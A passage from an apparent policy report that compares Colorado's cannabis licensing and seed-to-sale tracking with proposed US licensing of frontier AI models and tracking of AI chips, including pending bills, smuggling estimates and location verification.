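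In December it agreed dates with the six signatories. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

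On paper, companies may leave the federal government's audit scheme, but a company that left would know that the government had already taken a competitor's models off the market. The administration has not said publicly which models need its consent, what would make it refuse, or how a company could appeal.

### Bills in Congress

Licensing was briefly popular in 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how federal policy then shifted towards fear of overregulation and opposition to state AI laws. The first large draft federal bill of 2026 reflected that caution. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and obtain a form of third-party audit. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the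 Commerce Department's AI testing centre would have run the audit scheme, and independent companies would have regularly judged whether developers' precautions were adequate.

By December the leading bills went well beyond that.

| Bill | Who must comply, and when | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Developers of advanced models, before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent testers | No release without approval |
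| FRONTIER Act, revised, Representative Lori Trahan | Frontier developers; the July version set the line at 10^26 operations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent testers | The government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Frontier developers, before using a model internally or releasing it | The Commerce Secretary, after tests by government staff inside the company | Blocked release, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |
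| Ban Superintelligence Act, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Developers of "advanced" AI, before development and again before release | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Prison terms of 20 years for the worst offenders; 10-year bans from the industry |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, creates a licence in the strict sense. In September, Schiff (2026) had called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and argued that Congress had to make them compulsory for every company.

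Under the MONITOR Act, which requires a licence, a model stays off the market until the regulator has examined it. If the government has only a power to block, an unexamined model can go on sale. This is a real risk with a new agency, which may be as thinly staffed as the Division was before its market opened. A blocking power suits a regulator that can spot trouble quickly, while a licence protects the public better when the regulator is slow, though it makes everyone wait.

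The SAFE AI Act would partly avoid this problem by putting the testers inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills, in part because it would let officials limit how fast a developer's models may improve and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, officials could forbid fully automated AI research. The bill was also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If signed in early 2027, the bill would take full effect in the second half of 2028.

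The FRONTIER Act has changed most since its introduction. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the July version as a bill about "visibility" with an emergency power attached. According to the post, any developer past 10^26 operations would have had to file transparency and incident reports. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed a safety framework, registration and an annual audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have licensed the auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Colorado similarly licenses its testing laboratories. The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk by harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, the same figures California uses. The Future of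 Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws require this harm to come from a single incident.

Of the four bills in the table, only the Ban Superintelligence Act would license development itself. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill would pause advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The bill would ban outright any system that exceeds human thinking across fields or could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that developers would have to open their data centres and computer systems to the department, and that the department could change the definition of "advanced"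 as the technology changed.

Other proposals would intervene later or more weakly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in certain emergencies. Such an order would resemble revoking a licence, although companies would not have had to apply for one, and it could not reach copies of an open-weight model on private machines. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models, give companies a right to challenge the decision in federal court, and override state AI laws.

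The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require evaluation before release. The evaluation could not block the release and would lapse at a deadline. Colorado's 90-day limit on licence decisions similarly guarded against official delay.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

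### Could a regulator approve models as it approves drugs?

Many supporters of licensing have in mind the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether the agency's methods would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing whose results the regulator uses to decide whether a company may go on to its next step. By that definition, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act are approval regulation, but California's SB 53 is not.

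Testing and the regulator's power to veto a product strengthen each other. Because approval depends on test results, drug companies follow the regulator's testing methods and run more tests than they otherwise would. They also have new products coming, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the agency for years. That incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, which depend on frequent new releases.

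The arrangement works for drugs because of conditions that are easy to overlook. The FDA regulates an identifiable molecule and knows which company submitted the application. Researchers know most of what can go wrong and how to measure it. Liver damage, for instance, has a set of standard measurements. Companies must register their trials, so the agency knows about them. A company would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug widely, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products. Carpenter and Ezell mention marginal exceptions, such as people who grow their own cannabis for their health.

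Frontier AI lacks several of these conditions. Officials would struggle to define the product, since developers keep altering a model after its main training and others build on it. To address this, the July FRONTIER Act added the computation used in any "substantial modification" to the original total, but that helps only when the modification is large. Nobody can list all the harms an AI model might do, let alone estimate their probabilities. Those harms can also spread from one person or system to others, whereas a drug's side effects mostly stay with the patient. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it into a product, so there may be no single applicant who can answer for the result.

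AI fits the drug-approval model well in one respect. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation depends partly on having few enough companies for a regulator to watch, and very few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval should be abandoned. The FDA's methods developed alongside medical science, and cancer researchers did much to develop the phased trials the agency came to rely on. Carpenter and Ezell expect AI regulators to learn in a similar way, from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests. They also stress that the FDA can act after approval by ordering further trials, changing a label, collecting reports of side effects or taking a drug off the market, and that approval can exist alongside liability and other rules.

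This is a good reason to start with audits and incident reports, which would show a future licensing agency what to look for. But it is a weaker reason to delay licensing until the tests are good, because a dangerous model could arrive before then.

### The case against licensing

**Critics argue that licensing would protect the companies already in front.** Large developers have lawyers and a record of dealing with officials, which newcomers lack. The secret federal framework has already given smaller laboratories cause to complain. The FRONTIER Act's supporters answer, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office, that tying the duties to heavy spending on AI research leaves smaller companies free to build. But a challenger would face the full burden just as it became a serious rival, when the established developers already had their approvals. If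 Carpenter and Ezell are right that approval works best with few companies, a regulator might find a concentrated industry convenient.

Some people fear that delay would mean losing ground to China, and Trump describes AI as a winner-take-all race. Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement. When the government has held a model back, the wait has sometimes been short. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days before officials cleared a general launch. But that was a single model from a company on good terms with the administration, so it is thin evidence of how a permanent agency would behave. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of drug approval comes from the experiments beforehand, not from the agency's decision. For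 AI, the wait would therefore depend mostly on how much testing the law required.

The most serious objection to licensing is that an official who can refuse a licence can also use that power to punish an enemy or favour a friend. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other, or holding back a company's release while letting a rival in which the president's family had invested go ahead. There are already signs that the independence of government testers is under strain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's nominally independent testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

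The usual reply is that a licensing law would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. The Center for American Progress objects to unwritten licensing but accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Colorado's constitution gave cannabis licence applicants a timetable and a right to reasons if the state refused them, and AI developers currently have neither. A hostile regulator can still find a lawful reason to refuse a licence under written rules, but a court could check the decision against them.

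Some libertarian writers would rely on lawsuits and companies' own standards instead of licences. Carpenter and Ezell reply that one kind of regulation does not rule out another. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would combine a veto with liability. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth.

### What sets off the duty

Colorado requires a licence to sell any amount of cannabis commercially, so an inspector doesn't have to measure anything to know that a shop needs one. Almost every AI law and bill instead applies only above a threshold of computation, revenue or spending. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sold access to millions of people would have no obligations under SB 53, and model distillation makes it easier to build a capable model below the threshold.

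An AI agency that licensed everyone selling a model, as Colorado does with cannabis, could have many times more companies to watch than the Division has, most of them harmless. A minimum size lets the agency concentrate on the few developers most likely to build something dangerous, but it will miss dangerous exceptions below that size, as Newsom warned.

Sale would also be the wrong event to license, because a developer could use a dangerous model internally, or give the weights away and earn little from them. Revenue thresholds have the same weakness. California's law does better because its basic duties begin when a developer starts a large enough training run, and the SAFE AI Act would cover internal use. Colorado likewise licenses cannabis growers as well as shops.

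The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and the American department proposed in the Ban Superintelligence Act could change its own threshold. These powers would let officials keep up with the technology without waiting for new legislation, although a developer might learn late that it needed permission. Colorado has not needed that flexibility for ordinary cannabis, but its licensing requirement did depend on a definition of the plant. Hemp counted as a different crop, and chemists learned to turn its compounds into THC.

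## What does seed-to-sale tracking record, and what escapes it?

Colorado built METRC to track cannabis plants, so a company that makes THC from hemp starts with a crop that carries no METRC tag. Hemp growers register with the state's agriculture department instead, according to *Marijuana Policy Overview* (Catlett, 2025), a briefing for the legislature's budget committee. Congress legalised hemp in 2018. Manufacturers use toxic solvents to turn CBD, a hemp compound that does not intoxicate, into THC. According to ProPublica, Colorado banned this process and sales to its own residents, but let manufacturers keep making hemp products for other states. This left a cheap substitute for cannabis oil readily available.

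### What licensees enter

Growers start the record when the plant is a seed or seedling. Each plant gets a radio tag with its own number, which a scanner can read even when the label is hidden. Growers buy the tags from Metrc LLC (formerly Franwell), which developed the system and owns its core software.

The grower records a weight at harvest. Fresh cannabis loses water weight by the hour, which is presumably why a grower who sells whole wet plants must weigh them within two hours of cutting. Otherwise the grower dries the crop and separates the bud, the flower that people smoke, from the trim, which is everything else. Both go into tagged packages, which METRC then tracks. A manufacturer that makes oil from several packages creates a new package and lists the old ones as its source. If the oil makes someone ill, the Division can trace it back to a farm.

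When a package moves to another business, the sender records the contents, weight and price, and the receiver confirms what arrived. Laboratory results also go on the package's record. When a shop sells the product to a customer, it reports the sale, and the record ends there.

Licensees must include products in transit in their daily account of stock. A shop that opens with 40 jars and sells 12 should have 28 on the shelf and 28 recorded in the database. The system notifies licensees of apparent discrepancies, and ignoring these notices breaks the rules.

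Cannabis companies' employees, rather than state staff, do almost all of the tracking work. They weigh the plants, attach the tags and type in the numbers, and an investigator may or may not later compare those numbers with the stock. Under the Code of Colorado Regulations, anyone who enters data in a company's tracking system must hold an employee licence, so the Division knows who they are and has checked their criminal records. A radio tag identifies the package it is stuck to but cannot sense what is inside.

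### The mass-balance check

Regulators can test such a record without leaving their desks, because matter does not vanish. Whatever came into a business must have gone out again, been lost in some known way, or still be there. This is called a mass balance:

unexplained difference = (opening stock + material received) − (material shipped + recorded losses + closing stock)

Suppose a shop starts the month with 50 pounds of flower, receives 30, sells 35 and ends with 43. It should have 45 pounds left, so two are missing. Somebody stole them, sold them off the books or made a mistake, and an investigator has a reason to visit.

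The check is weaker wherever the material changes form. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a normal crop loses 75% to 80% of its weight as it dries. A harvest of 1,000 pounds should then yield 200 to 250 pounds of dry cannabis. A grower who gets 240 pounds can record 205 and divert the other 35 without making the entry look odd. At the state's average wholesale price for bud in late 2025, $649 a pound, those 35 pounds would be worth about $22,700 even on the legal market. Regulators can't make the range much narrower, because yields vary.

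The Division uses METRC data to work out what is normal at each step of growing, harvesting and packaging, and then looks for businesses that stand out. This should catch careless or greedy companies, but it is less useful against one that keeps its false entries close to the average. The average is also calculated from licensees' own entries, so if enough companies cheated in the same way, the honest ones would stand out.

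### Two illegal movements that cancel out

A mass balance can add up exactly even when nearly everything in the record is false. The table uses invented numbers for a manufacturer that buys 100 pounds of plant material, with an expected yield of 10 pounds of oil.

| | Recorded in METRC | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plant material received | 100 lb | 100 lb |
| Plant material turned into oil | 100 lb | None |
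| Plant material sent out of the state | None | 100 lb |
| Hemp oil brought in | None | 10 lb |
| Oil sold to shops | 10 lb | 10 lb |

The METRC entries balance to the last pound. The manufacturer has diverted the cannabis, which it can sell in a state where the drug is still illegal and more expensive. It has also inverted hemp oil, which now has licensed records leading back to a tagged plant. Doing both hides the discrepancy that either would leave alone. If the company had only diverted the cannabis, it would have no oil to show for 100 pounds of material. If it had only brought in hemp oil, it would still have 100 pounds of plant material that it had recorded as used.

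Kyle Lambert, the Division's deputy senior director, told industry representatives in March 2026 that the agency feared banned hemp was pushing down the price of cannabis in Colorado and helping high-grade cannabis reach the illegal market elsewhere, according to a recording ProPublica reviewed. His remarks show that the Division took the scheme seriously, but not how often anyone has used it.

The balance compares some of a company's entries with others, so it cannot detect false entries that are consistent with each other. Detecting those requires evidence from outside the database. An investigator could arrive unannounced and ask to see the 100 pounds, follow a delivery van, or have a laboratory test for traces of the chemicals used on hemp. Lambert said the Division would love to watch premises and track vehicles but was not equipped to. In the best-known case so far, the first warning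 came from a laboratory. Osher and Wyloge reported that its owner telephoned the Division in April 2024 after a routine test found methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, in a popular brand of vapes. Investigators discovered only after that call that the vapes came from hemp. The manufacturer, Ware Hause, surrendered its licence.

### Cannabis at a penny a pound

The prices that licensees record when they sell to each other did offer one clue. Lambert told the meeting that manufacturers often entered sales at a penny or a dollar a pound, while unprocessed cannabis can fetch more than $600 a pound, depending on the type. He said there was "a lot of really crap data" in the system, which made it hard for the Division to act on it.

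Tax is one explanation for the low prices. Colorado charges a 15% excise tax when cannabis leaves the farm for a manufacturer or shop. The tax generally applies to the contract price when the two businesses are unrelated. Related businesses could choose any price they liked, so their tax is based on an average market rate that the state sets every quarter. In the last quarter of 2025 the average rate for trim meant for extraction was $75 a pound, which makes the tax on 100 pounds $1,125. At a contract price of a dollar a pound the tax is $15, and at a penny it is 15 cents. For 100 pounds of bud, the tax is $9,735 at the average rate of $649 a pound and $15 at a dollar a pound.

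Fraud with hemp would also explain some of the low prices, though this is an inference. A manufacturer that plans to use hemp oil needs a record of buying cannabis more than it needs the cannabis. If the grower keeps the plants and sells them elsewhere, a dollar a pound may be a reasonable price for the record alone.

The nominal prices can also have innocent explanations. When regulators asked about them, companies usually answered that they had entered placeholders while they were still negotiating. Dominique Mendiola, the Division's senior director, told ProPublica that Lambert had been speaking frankly about the scale of the problem, and that "nominal-dollar transactions do not amount to definitive evidence of non-compliance". She's right, because the tax ignores the price in a sale between related companies, so a price of a dollar need not cost the state anything. The placeholder defence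 would be fairly easy to test. A real placeholder should be replaced by a real price within weeks, so the Division could list the entries that nobody ever corrected and investigate those first.

Even low prices with innocent explanations can reduce tax revenue, because the state calculates its average market rate from the median price of recent transactions. A few absurdly low prices would hardly move the median, but a large number would lower it, and every company paying tax at the average rate would then pay less. Whether this has happened depends on which entries the state excludes. The average rate for bud was at a record low in late 2025, down 51% in five years, but falling demand could account for much of that.

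In an April 2026 bulletin, the Division described the nominal prices as a pattern of non-compliance by some manufacturers and growers. It warned that companies caught passing off hemp as cannabis could lose their licences, and promised emergency rules. ProPublica reported that the Division would not release the transaction records, even with the companies' names removed. The Division had not issued the emergency rules by the end of the spring legislative session.

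### How much hemp is there?

Nobody has measured how much of the market is hemp. Jordan Wellington, a lobbyist and consultant for the cannabis industry, told the March meeting that hemp had become "like, half the market". Wellington knows the trade well, but he was pressing regulators to crack down, and he did not explain how he got the figure or which part of the market he meant. Lambert, a senior Division official, said the number of hemp-derived products was "larger than we can quantify". The claim that the state has lost millions of dollars in tax also comes from industry insiders, and there is no official estimate.

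The closest thing to a measurement is a small test by The Denver Gazette and ProPublica. Reporters bought 14 vapes from dispensaries and had them tested, and three (21%) contained compounds and residues that experts considered signs of hemp. Even if the reporters had chosen the vapes at random, a sample of 14 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 51%, so the result neither confirms nor refutes Wellington's estimate. The test also covered only vapes. Hemp oil can go into edibles too, but it cannot pass for dried flower, which is a large part of what shops sell.

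The result does show that licensed shops were selling products with signs of hemp, even though the products had passed through a system meant to trace each one to a cannabis plant. A state could properly estimate how common such products are by testing a few hundred products bought at random, which would cost little compared with the tax at stake.

### Who checks the entries

False entries are riskier when inspectors have time to count stock, but Colorado has fewer inspectors than it used to. In its 2023 audit, the Colorado Office of the State Auditor counted about 50 investigators in the Division's four regional offices. By 2025 the Division had 26 for some 2,100 licences. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but a fall of roughly half is consistent with the Division's finances. In October 2026 it could afford 84 of its 158 staff (Castillo, 2026, *Colorado's Weed Regulator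 Can Afford 84 of Its 158 Staffers*).

The Division depends heavily on licence fees, and the number of licences fell from more than 3,500 in 2021 to about 2,700, according to the Denver weekly Westword. Legislators twice refused the Department of Revenue about $2.4 million in extra money, in 2022 and 2023, and the Division took a loan of just over $3 million that licensees would ultimately have to repay. MJBizDaily's *CO seeks higher marijuana licensing fees to bridge enforcement shortfall* (2023) reported that by June 2023 the Division was running a deficit and the department wanted to raise the fees. In 2025 the legislature added a small share of cannabis sales tax to the Division's fund.

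Fees are a poor way to pay for policing a shrinking industry. When prices fall, companies close and the regulator loses income, just as the surviving companies have more reason to cut corners. Wellington said that honest manufacturers were already under pressure to do so. An AI licensing agency that relied on fees from a few developers would face a different risk, because losing one or two of them could leave it badly short of money.

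In 2025 Colorado's investigators looked into about 2,829 licences, according to The Marijuana Herald, or roughly two a week each. Of those checks, 846 led to administrative action, with about $1.1 million in fines, Marijuana Moment reported. That is an average of $1,300 per action, about as much as the excise tax on 13 pounds of bud. Many of the fines were presumably unrelated to tracking, but an average this low probably does little to deter a company from making a false entry.

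The 2023 audit, which covered July 2018 to June 2022, found that the Division inspected shops unevenly. Each month its analysts listed the shops that inspectors had never visited or had not visited for two years. Of the 567 shops that appeared on at least one list, 182 got no in-person targeted inspection in the four years, and 75 of those had never had one. Inspectors visited another shop 19 times. The pandemic explains some of this, and the Division said it might have looked into some of the 182 shops in other ways. Inspectors also told the auditors that distance mattered, because visiting a remote shop could take much of a working day.

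A more basic problem was that the Division could not sort shops by risk. Its policy was to inspect high-risk businesses first, such as those under criminal investigation, but neither METRC nor the licensing database had a field to mark them. Staff kept details of investigations in a separate spreadsheet and had to look up a shop's records one by one to tell whether it was high-risk. Despite having years of data on every plant, inspectors still chose shops partly because they were near each other.

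The auditors also reviewed a random sample of 20 investigations, which had found 44 violations. The Division took no disciplinary action on 26 of the violations, either giving a warning or doing nothing. The sample included 12 serious violations of the tracking rules, the category that covers misstatements and omissions in METRC. The Division suspended licences over three of the 12 and took no disciplinary action on the other nine. State rules allow a fine of up to $100,000 for such violations.

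The auditors warned that twenty investigations are too few to give a rate for the whole industry. Some of the leniency was also reasonable. In one case a fault in a shop's till software had kept two days of sales out of METRC, and the shop fixed it as soon as an inspector pointed it out. But the Division had usually not written down its reasons, so for 40 of the 44 violations the auditors could not tell why it had chosen one response over another. State rules also gave no level of severity for 58% of the alleged violations the Division had investigated over the four years.

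The Division agreed to all the recommendations on inspections and enforcement. According to the Colorado Department of Revenue's *Audit Recommendation Status Report* (2024), by November 2024 it had revised its inspection reports, policies and penalty rules, and only the new case-management software was unfinished. Two years later another state audit found that the Division was still failing to meet its inspection schedules, Osher reported. Better lists and policies had not made up for its shortage of staff.

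### The contract nobody else could bid for

Metrc LLC won its first Colorado contract in open competition in 2011. The contract covered the medical market and was worth $1 million over seven years. By March 2013, nine months before recreational sales began, the state had spent more than $1 million developing the system and could not find another $400,000 to start using it, according to KUNC's *Auditors Critical of Colorado's Medical Marijuana Enforcement* (2013).

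When the contract ran out in October 2018, the Department of Revenue gave Metrc another, for eight years and $856,000, without inviting other bids. State law allows this only if there is only one product that can meet the need and only one company that can supply it. The department argued in writing that Metrc owned the METRC software, so nobody else could maintain it. That was true, but the argument depended on the state keeping METRC. The day after the department published its plan, a rival company wrote to say that it ran tracking systems for several states and to ask to compete. Officials replied by asking whether it could maintain Metrc's software.

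The auditors found four companies, including Metrc, that had contracts with other states before 2018, and at least one of Metrc's rivals was using radio tags. They also found a 2011 form on which the department had entered "Sole Source" as its plan for the next contract. The department disputed the finding, saying that the rivals' systems were not equivalent and that its staff had researched the market, although the research was not in the file. It did agree to tighten its guidance.

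The state's own rules had limited its choice of supplier, since they required radio tags and the department believed that only Metrc could supply a regulator's system that used them. CRB Monitor News (2025) reported that radio-tag requirements had left some other states with Metrc as their only option. Any government that writes a particular chip-tracking technology into law could also end up with one supplier and little leverage over it.

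Colorado changed its rules in November 2023 so that companies without radio tags could bid for the next contract, according to MJBizDaily's *Colorado revises cannabis traceability rules to potentially open competition* (2023). Licensees still had to use the tags in the meantime, and Metrc could bid again. In September 2025 the Colorado Department of Revenue told legislators that it expected to award the contract within weeks. Its briefing slides, *Seed to Sale Tracking* (2025), list $3.98 million set aside for the contract, more than four times the value of the 2018 contract, and a maximum term of ten years. The slides did not name a winner, and it is unclear who has run the system since the old contract expired in October 2026.

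Metrc would have been hard to beat, since in the summer of 2025 it bought the government business of BioTrack, one of its main competitors (MJBizDaily, *Missouri cannabis regulators seek alternatives to track-and-trace leader Metrc*). Changing supplier can also go badly. New Mexico introduced a new tracking system in 2026, and shops there blamed its technical errors for losses of tens of thousands of dollars, according to Montaño (2026), *Cannabis retailers say a new state mandated system is losing them tens...* A group of the shops tried to challenge the system in court. Licensees will still enter the weights themselves, whichever company has the Colorado contract.

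## Can AI chips and computing power be tracked like plants?

Some of METRC's weaknesses come from the plant, which loses weight as it dries and which people can grow at home. Inspectors can count AI chips individually, and people can't make them at home. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. A register could therefore begin with delivery records from a few sellers instead of daily entries for some 2,100 licences.

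The chips are also expensive enough to justify checking each one. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). That is about $34,000 a chip, roughly the wholesale price of 52 pounds of Colorado bud in late 2025.

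Large numbers of chips also use a lot of electricity. A Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand's data centres total only a few hundred megawatts, so anyone who compared the two figures had reason to ask where the servers were running.

These advantages hold only while the owner of a registered chip is using it. They shrink when a company rents time on someone else's chips or uses chips sold before the register began. They don't help once somebody has copied a model's weights.

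### How much training can a set of chips do?

Compute thresholds count operations, and a register counts chips. The link between them is a short formula:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is a chip's average speed over the whole run, including time spent waiting, as a share of its rated speed. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 35% utilisation. Together the chips perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, takes 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19), or about 2.9 million seconds, which is 33 days.

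A register supplies the first two numbers, but the other two have to come from the developer's own logs. If a regulator knew that the run had used 100,000 chips for 33 days, but not whether utilisation was 30% or 40%, its estimate of the total could be anywhere from 8.6 × 10^25 to 1.14 × 10^26, a range that includes the legal threshold. Utilisation is the AI equivalent of drying loss in a cannabis harvest. A meter inside the chip would narrow the range if the regulator trusted it.

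The count also measures capacity rather than use. Running all year at 35%, the same 100,000 chips could complete 11 training runs of 10^26 operations each, or they could be used only to answer customers' questions, with no training at all.

### Chips that go missing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so diversion in this market mostly means smuggling to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into the country, roughly a third of China's total.

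Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the figure in two ways. Its researchers added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 in all, then discounted the doubtful allegations and scaled the total up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Separately, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

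The two results agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Both rely on some of the same cases, and the first depends heavily on an assumed detection rate of about 25%, which the researchers based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second uses a method from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose own median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. Still, the estimate has a stated method and range, which no one has provided for the share of hemp in Colorado's vapes.

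The Division's mass-balance check on cannabis is simpler to apply to chips, which don't lose weight through evaporation. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, leaving 50,000 unexplained. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

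In December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf (Associated Press, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The case has not gone to trial. Whatever its outcome, the audit shows that even an exact count is only as reliable as whoever does the counting, because the auditor in this case had sold the goods it was counting.

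A better check compares records kept by people who have no reason to make them agree. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of $3.2 billion is worth investigating. In METRC, one company can enter both of the figures being compared, whereas a smuggler would have to control two customs services to make their records match.

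*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, used similar outside evidence. Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings pointed to several routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Customs officers also catch some shipments directly. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia had introduced permits for shipping American AI chips the year before, under pressure from Washington, but a permit system does little about mislabeled shipments unless someone inspects them.

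### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a regulator check where a chip is without physically inspecting it. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main method, which relies on trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply, in which the chip uses a secret key built in by the manufacturer to prove its identity.

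A server can work out the farthest a chip could be by timing its reply to a question, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the question left, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the limit falls to 500 kilometres if the signal went by fibre all the way. The chip is probably nearer still, since cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to answer. A cautious inspector would use 750 kilometres, because a radio link can come close to the full speed of light.

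The method works because cheating can only add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. For example, if a chip that should be in a data centre near Singapore answers a server there in 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in China. The southern tip of China's island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds.

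The same reply is weaker evidence in Hanoi, which is under 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. To rule out a location in China, the inspector would need a round trip of about a millisecond, and a slow network could make an honest owner fail the check.

The chip's key is also a better label than a plant tag, because someone can move a tag from one package to another, but the key stays inside the chip unless an attacker extracts it. A chip that stops responding is harder to deal with. It may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or behind a new firewall. The regulator then has to send an inspector to look, and an agency with too few inspectors will have a growing list of unresponsive chips.

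In December 2025, Nvidia said it was building software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and that customers could choose whether to install it. An optional check can help honest owners find lost equipment, but smugglers would not install it.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the House version's sponsors. The Act would require exporters to equip chips with a way to show whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By July the Act was due to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, one of the Act's supporters.

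In early December it appeared in the text the two chambers had negotiated. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. The text was to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

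Two other chip bills are in the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in which AI chips go to China, and the Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

The Chip Security Act does not specify which check exporters must use. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gave the Commerce Secretary up to a year to impose a "chip security mechanism" that could be hardware, software or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as the possible mechanisms.

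Judging by METRC, the choice among these verification methods matters more than whether the act passes. If Commerce accepts companies' own statements, it will have built a second database of what licensees choose to enter. Inspections would be better, but an owner with a week's notice can move chips, and Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, points out that "periodic" need not mean unannounced.

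In one alleged case on Epoch AI's list, a $120 million order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff. The list excludes attempts known to have failed, so the visit presumably did not stop the sale.

### The chipmakers' objections

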